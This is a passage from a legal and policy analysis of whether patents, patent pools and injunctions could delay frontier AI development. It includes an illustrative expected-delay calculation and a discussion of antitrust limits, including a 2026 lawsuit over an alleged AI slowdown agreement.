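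Unlike the firms Kennedy had in mind, an activist refuses all fees, so it can argue more convincingly that money would not compensate it. A recent case suggests that this argument might not be enough to win an injunction. Collision Communications, which does not sell the invention it patented, asked a Texas court to stop Samsung from using it. *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways* reports that Judge Rodney Gilstrap accepted that Collision had suffered irreparable harm and that money would not be adequate compensation, but refused the injunction in 2026 because Collision failed on the balance of hardships and the public interest.

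Those two conditions would be the hardest for an activist to meet, because the activist would be asking a judge to shut down a service that millions of people use. The activist could argue that stopping a dangerous product serves the public interest. But the judge would then have to decide how dangerous the product was, and might prefer to leave that question to Congress.

The US government has been trying to make injunctions easier to get. On 27 February 2026, the Justice Department and the patent office told the court in the Collision case that patent owners who don't use their inventions can also suffer irreparable harm, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And USPTO Urge Courts To Consider Injunctions For Non‑Practicing Patentees* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reported in March that no court had granted an injunction in any case where the government had filed such a statement.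 In another of these cases, Radian Memory Systems dropped its request for an injunction against Samsung after Samsung produced evidence that weakened Radian's claim of immediate harm, according to Patent Progress' *DOJ Misses the Mark on Injunctions* (2025).

#### Governments and other countries

An injunction would not stop the US government. A federal statute lets it use any patented invention without permission, and the statute also covers contractors acting with its authorisation. The owner can claim only reasonable compensation. Calvin and Leung cite *Astornet v. BAE Systems* (2015), in which the Federal Circuit applied this rule to companies that supplied airport-security equipment to the government. British law has a similar rule, known as Crown use. An activist could therefore do little with patents to hold back AI for cyberattacks or autonomous weapons if the main customer is a government.

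The activist also needs patents in every country where a lab might work. An American lab could use a patented training method in a data centre abroad and bring the weights home. The US rule against importing the products of a patented process might not stop this, because the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that the rule covers manufactured physical goods and not information, and model weights look more like information.

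German courts grant injunctions much more readily than American courts, so a German patent might be easier to enforce, but it would affect only what the lab did in Germany. Many countries can also order an owner to license an invention that it fails to use. The Paris Convention, a patent treaty, allows this three years after the grant or four years after filing, whichever is later. Governments have rarely used this power, but an owner that refused every licence on principle would give them an unusually good reason to.

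#### Finishing in time

Finally, the activist has to win before the technique becomes obsolete. The Collision case began in 2023, and the court was still considering an injunction in February 2026. If an activist applied for a patent in January 2027, received it three years later and sued at once, a lawsuit of similar length would end in 2032 or later. Meanwhile, the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only a few months.

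The lab could also finish training long before the court ruled. An order to stop using the method might not make the lab withdraw a model it had already trained. The activist would have more time with a patent on a method that labs use every day, such as a way of running models.

### An example of the expected delay

The value of the plan depends on the chance that every step succeeds and on how much the activist's patent application teaches the labs. The expected net delay is

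*P* × *D* − *S*

where *P* is the chance that all eight steps succeed, *D* is the delay if they do, and *S* is the expected speed-up from disclosing the method. The figures below are invented. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. *D* is two years, or 730 days, in both cases.

| | Secret training method | Visible product feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activist invents it first | 20% | 20% |
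| Claims cover what labs do | 30% | 40% |
| Activist detects the use | 20% | 90% |
| Patent survives a challenge | 50% | 50% |
| Court grants an injunction | 20% | 20% |
| Government doesn't authorise the use | 90% | 90% |
| Labs can't escape by moving abroad | 40% | 60% |
| Case ends before the method is obsolete or labs design around it | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that every step succeeds (*P*) | 0.009% | 0.12% |
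| Expected delay (*P* × *D*) | 1.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Expected speed-up (*S*) | 72 hours | 14 hours |
| Net effect | Labs are 70 hours faster | Labs are 6 hours slower |

The speed-up for the training method is based on an assumed 10% chance that the published application saves the labs 30 days. For the product feature, the assumed chance is 2%, because labs can learn about a feature by looking at a rival's product.

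In this example, the patent on the training method does more harm than good, even though the activist loses nothing else and success would bring a two-year delay. To break even, *P* would have to be 3 ÷ 730, or about 0.4%, which is 48 times its value in the table. If all eight chances were equal, each would have to be just over 50% to reach that.

Doubling any percentage doubles *P*, but the smallest ones matter most because they have the most room to rise. Making detection certain would raise *P* fivefold, and making an injunction certain would raise it fivefold again. The activist would still need to double its chance of finishing in time. Removing the risk of government use would raise *P* by only a ninth.

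Two years is also a generous estimate of the delay. If the activist stops one lab and another is three months behind, the world gets the capability at most three months later. With *D* at 90 days, *P* would have to be above 3% to outweigh the same speed-up. The activist would need to stop every lab near the front to cause a longer delay.

The activist could reduce the speed-up by filing a confidential application only in the US, and labs might already depend on the method by the time they could read the patent. But without patents elsewhere, the activist could not stop labs from moving the work abroad.

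Buying a patent would avoid the speed-up, because the method is already public, and would remove the need to invent it first. With no speed-up to subtract, the expected delay in the product example would rise to about four days. This is the best version of the plan, but it depends on finding a seller. NCR might once have sold its patents on convolutional networks cheaply, but Google is unlikely to sell its transformer patents to someone who intends to stop everyone using them.

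### Do damages and easier targets rescue the plan?

The calculation counts only an injunction as success, but a patent owner can win damages without one. A US court must award at least a reasonable royalty for infringement and can triple the damages, for example if the infringement was deliberate. Supporters of the plan can therefore argue that the risk of damages would deter labs.

Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year from a service that uses the patented method, and a court sets the royalty at 0.25%. The lab owes $50 million a year, or $150 million if the court triples the damages. Either amount is less than 1% of its revenue, so it would probably pay and carry on. A start-up with $5 million in the bank might not survive the legal costs of the same lawsuit. Lawsuits for damages would therefore deter small companies most, although they are the least able to build the most powerful models.

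Products that anyone can inspect are also easier targets than secret training methods, as assumed in the table. So are published methods and models with released weights. An activist who thinks freely available weights are the main danger might welcome this, because the threat of lawsuits could discourage developers from releasing them.

But the threat would work only against developers in countries where the activist has patents, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Calvin and Leung warn that companies in a litigious industry would publish less, since a published model can serve as evidence of infringement. Outside researchers would then have fewer models to examine for safety problems, and labs that already keep their methods secret would be no easier to sue.

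### Antitrust limits on pools

A pool avoids most of the eight steps because its members consent to its rules. But that consent is an agreement between firms, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids such agreements if they unreasonably restrain trade. An activist that refuses licences on its own does not have this problem, because it has not agreed to anything with a competitor.

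Patent pools can be legal. In 1997 the Justice Department told the companies planning a pool of patents on MPEG-2, a video format, that it did not intend to challenge the pool. Under the plan, an independent expert would check that each patent was essential to the format, the pool would license anyone on the same terms, and members could still license their own patents separately. A pool with ethical rules would have to turn some applicants away, so unlike the MPEG-2 pool, it could not promise to be open to everyone.

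Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

A closer precedent is the arrangement among American car makers to share patents on devices that reduced exhaust pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the companies and their trade association, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay the devices by agreeing not to compete in developing or installing them. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. An AI pool would aim to slow a dangerous technology rather than one that protects the public, but a court would have to be able to tell the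 two apart.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may test how courts treat AI companies that agree to slow down. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. They say that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, which makes subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

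The alleged agreement began with an essay of 12 September in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on slowing AI development and said the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction, but they do not claim that the companies' safety fears are false.

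The plaintiffs are far from certain to win. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and the companies can argue that executives who express similar views have not made an agreement. On 3 October the case was still at an early stage and the court had not certified a class, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026). An agreement would be easier to prove against a patent pool, because its members would have signed one. Plaintiffs would only have to argue that its terms were unreasonable.

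Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, and some senators have tried to do this (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shut out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

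Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Several thought courts could already tell a narrow safety agreement from a disguised cartel, but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said that, because of the *Professional Engineers* case, courts may not be able to weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all.

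In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic and argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety. For example, a pool could ask the Justice Department to review its rules in advance, as the MPEG-2 companies did. The department would be more likely to accept a rule against helping customers make biological weapons than a limit on how fast members may improve their models, because the weapons rule restricts no lawful business. But most AI companies already forbid such uses, so the easiest rule to approve would also change their behaviour least.
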